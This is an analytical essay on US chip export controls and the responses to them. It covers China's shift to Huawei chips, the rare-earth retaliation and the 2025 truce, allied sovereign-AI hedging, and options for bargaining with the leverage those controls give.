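China has responded to American chip controls by making more of its own chips and restricting exports of minerals that American factories need. Governments friendly to the United States have mostly kept buying American technology, but have also started national AI projects in case Washington cuts them off. These responses weaken threats to cut off access, but the chip chokepoint has so far remained more effective than sales figures suggest.

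### China's own chips

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. It was 34% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than before.

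Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, cites a much lower figure for Nvidia, a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that it would have 8% of the Chinese market in 2026. Bernstein and IDC may be counting different things. IDC did not say which products make up the 34%, or whether they include Nvidia's advanced B200 and B300 chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). American rules keep those chips out of China, so if IDC did count them, some of the chips in Nvidia's share were smuggled.

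Counting chips also makes Huawei look stronger than it is. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips would have only about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s compared with 23 million. Epoch AI's breakdown also shows that many of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory.

| Huawei chip | Expected output in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
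|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung high-bandwidth memory, and some that smugglers brought in during 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore need memory that the controls are supposed to keep out. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. If Huawei could get high-bandwidth memory only from Chinese firms, the total computing power of the chips it produces might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

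Making more chips may not be enough to catch up. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but still finds that its computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese suppliers as a group. It forecasts that they will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, but still have only about 13% of the world market.

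Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's, but it is more than enough to break a fixed limit on training, and so is the existing stock of smuggled chips. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would supply 29 clusters of the size in the earlier example, each with the power of 30,000 H100s. Even 1% of Nvidia's output would supply seven. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so real training runs would take longer than the 97 days in the example, and Nvidia still dominates frontier training in China (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). But a government that wanted one forbidden run could give it the best chips and engineers in the country.

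China is further from replacing the machines that make the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest foundry, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 80,000 in 2027. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC relies mainly on imported lithography machines for its advanced wafers, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The Chinese government is trying to create a market for domestic toolmakers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese firms.

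### Whether the controls caused the shift

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US restricted chip exports to it in October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its industrial plan a year later set a target of making 70% of the chips it used by 2025. But Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia, whose chips were better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often complained that American controls forced the company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Huawei did gain customers who would otherwise have had little reason to try its chips.

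Since 2025 the Chinese government has also restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. Chinese companies need their own government's approval even for Nvidia chips the United States allows them to buy, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* describes H200 shipments as in "regulatory limbo", while Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion.

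When the United States began to allow more chip sales to China, China restricted those sales itself. This suggests that self-sufficiency is now a policy in its own right and not only a response to the controls. But China might not have pursued it as hard without them. Its officials had watched the United States ban, permit and tax the same kinds of chip within a few years, so they had good reason to expect another reversal.

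The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers but made it harder for them to get machines and memory. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes similarly mixed effects on AI developers, who faced higher costs and more uncertainty but adapted by using permitted chips and more efficient models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. This doesn't establish how long a control can last, which matters if a government needs it for only ten years.

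China's import limits also give the United States less to bargain with. A buyer that refuses the H200 has already accepted much of the loss that an American ban would impose, so an offer to sell it more isn't worth much.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In December 2024, the day after the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its chip export controls, China retaliated by banning sales to American buyers of three other minerals: gallium, germanium and antimony.

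The larger confrontation began in April 2025, when President Trump announced steep new tariffs and China then began to require export licences for seven rare earths. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Ford, for example, closed a car plant in Chicago for a week. In May the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it allowed them again after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Later in July the United States also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick described as part of the deal over magnets.

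At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. This Affiliates Rule threatened many Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls so far. They added five rare earths and covered some products that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made in Taiwan. Exports for making advanced chips would need case-by-case approval.

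Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later and agreed on a truce. Trump lowered some tariffs, and China agreed to buy soybeans, act against chemicals used to make fentanyl, and pause its October controls. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. In November 2026, both governments extended their pauses, but only by about two months.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
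|---|---|
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 American entities | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| The American Affiliates Rule | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
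| American controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | In force |

These dates come from both governments' announcements (including Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026; Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026; AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; The News International, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licence requirements have stayed in force, so China can still slow deliveries of dysprosium and terbium. Both metals are used in high-performance magnets for cars and missiles.

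The truce is the clearest case of one chokepoint neutralising another. The United States shelved a major export control within six weeks of issuing it, and China paused the controls it had announced in the meantime. But the bargain also covered tariffs and soybeans, so pressure over rare earths doesn't fully explain the US decision. Despite that pressure, the main chip controls have stayed in force throughout the truce.

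The truce also did not stop the United States from adding new restrictions. On 16 November 2026, it announced its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ganglani reports that China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that it threatened countermeasures. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved. On 24 November, China nevertheless extended its pause on the mineral ban.

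Analysts disagree about whether the United States or China has the upper hand. Some told Reuters that Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026 while Xi had strengthened his position, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China urgently needs to stop American controls from escalating. The defence bill now before Congress would ban Blackwell sales and may test the truce before it expires in January.

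China's hold over rare earths can weaken too. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China restricted rare earth exports to Japan, which then got about 90% of its supply from China. Japan financed an Australian producer, built up stocks and found ways to use less, and over the next decade its dependence fell to about 60%. Japan became much less vulnerable, but China was still its main supplier. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a similar approach, buying a large stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteeing it a minimum price.

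### How allies hedge

Allied governments have more to lose by retaliating, because many of them rely on the United States for defence. Since December 2023, a European Union law has let the bloc respond to economic coercion with its own trade restrictions. The EU is also home to ASML, but stopping ASML's exports would hurt European companies as well. Most allies have instead looked for ways to depend less on American technology.

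By January 2026, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national initiatives to build AI capabilities free of foreign control, according to a CNAS index cited in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026). The count does not measure the size of the projects, but it shows that governments were already hedging before the American order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. The order gave them a concrete example of the risk. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

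The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four assurance levels for cloud services. Such ratings can help a ministry keep its most sensitive work with providers that a foreign government can't order to cut it off. The Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. But Europe has no rival to Nvidia, so most of those data centres would probably run on American chips.

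Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, think only a handful of states could build every part of a national AI project themselves. They estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The cost of training a leading model also grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. More states could control where a model runs, who uses it and what happens to the data.

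This limited independence is still useful. If a country runs a model on chips it owns, a foreign developer can't switch the model off, and a ban on chip sales would take years to have its full effect. But the country needs a model it can download, and the best of those are Chinese. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least 35 H100s to run, so a government that chose it to avoid depending on American models might still be buying Nvidia's chips.

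Kimi K3 is also weaker than the models it would replace. In tests by British and American government institutes, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable but also more politically exposed fallback than many people assume.

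Other governments have sought closer ties with the country that controls the chokepoint, as Singapore did after the November rule. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in December 2025, had 24 signatories by July 2026, including Britain, Japan and Australia. They promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". A government can sign that declaration and also fund a national AI project.

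### What to do with leverage that may fade

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States should keep its chip controls because Huawei can't catch up under them. But the US advantage in memory, at least, seems unlikely to last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. A government that wants to bargain with its control over memory would do better to start soon. If it uses the time only to stay ahead, it will have no agreement to rely on when China catches up.

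Another option is to trade export controls for limits on AI while the controls still have value. The truce shows that both governments will bargain over export controls, though that bargaining has covered tariffs and minerals, not training runs. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit mentions more cooperation on AI, which falls far short of a treaty. China's import limits suggest that finished Nvidia chips would win few concessions. Memory might win more, since the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to relax its memory controls as part of a trade deal. But a government can't take back memory or machines it has sold if the buyer later breaks the agreement, so it would have to deliver them in stages or offer rented computing instead.

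Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the assumption behind both approaches, that chips will remain a chokepoint. It argues that smugglers get around the controls and that developers such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. It recommends that the United States share with its allies a system with several layers of control, including limits on training compute, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people use models. An adversary would find it harder to evade all these layers than to evade chip controls alone. But the United States and its allies control most of the layers, so China would still need to be persuaded to accept the rules.

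A third group would limit what the gatekeeper may do so that other states can safely depend on it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee could include the notice and listed grounds that Chavez proposes and still let the United States act against a state that breaks an agreed rule. American officials may not want to give up a power whose future uses they can't foresee. But allies would have little reason to drop their own projects if the next president could cancel the guarantee.

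States object to having no part in writing the rules, as well as to the risk of losing access. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten of the EU's 27 members in its top tier and limited the chips that the other seventeen, including Poland, could buy. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and Polish ministers objected too. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took full effect, but the November 2026 rule again singles out countries that had no vote on it and can comment only on the same terms as any company.
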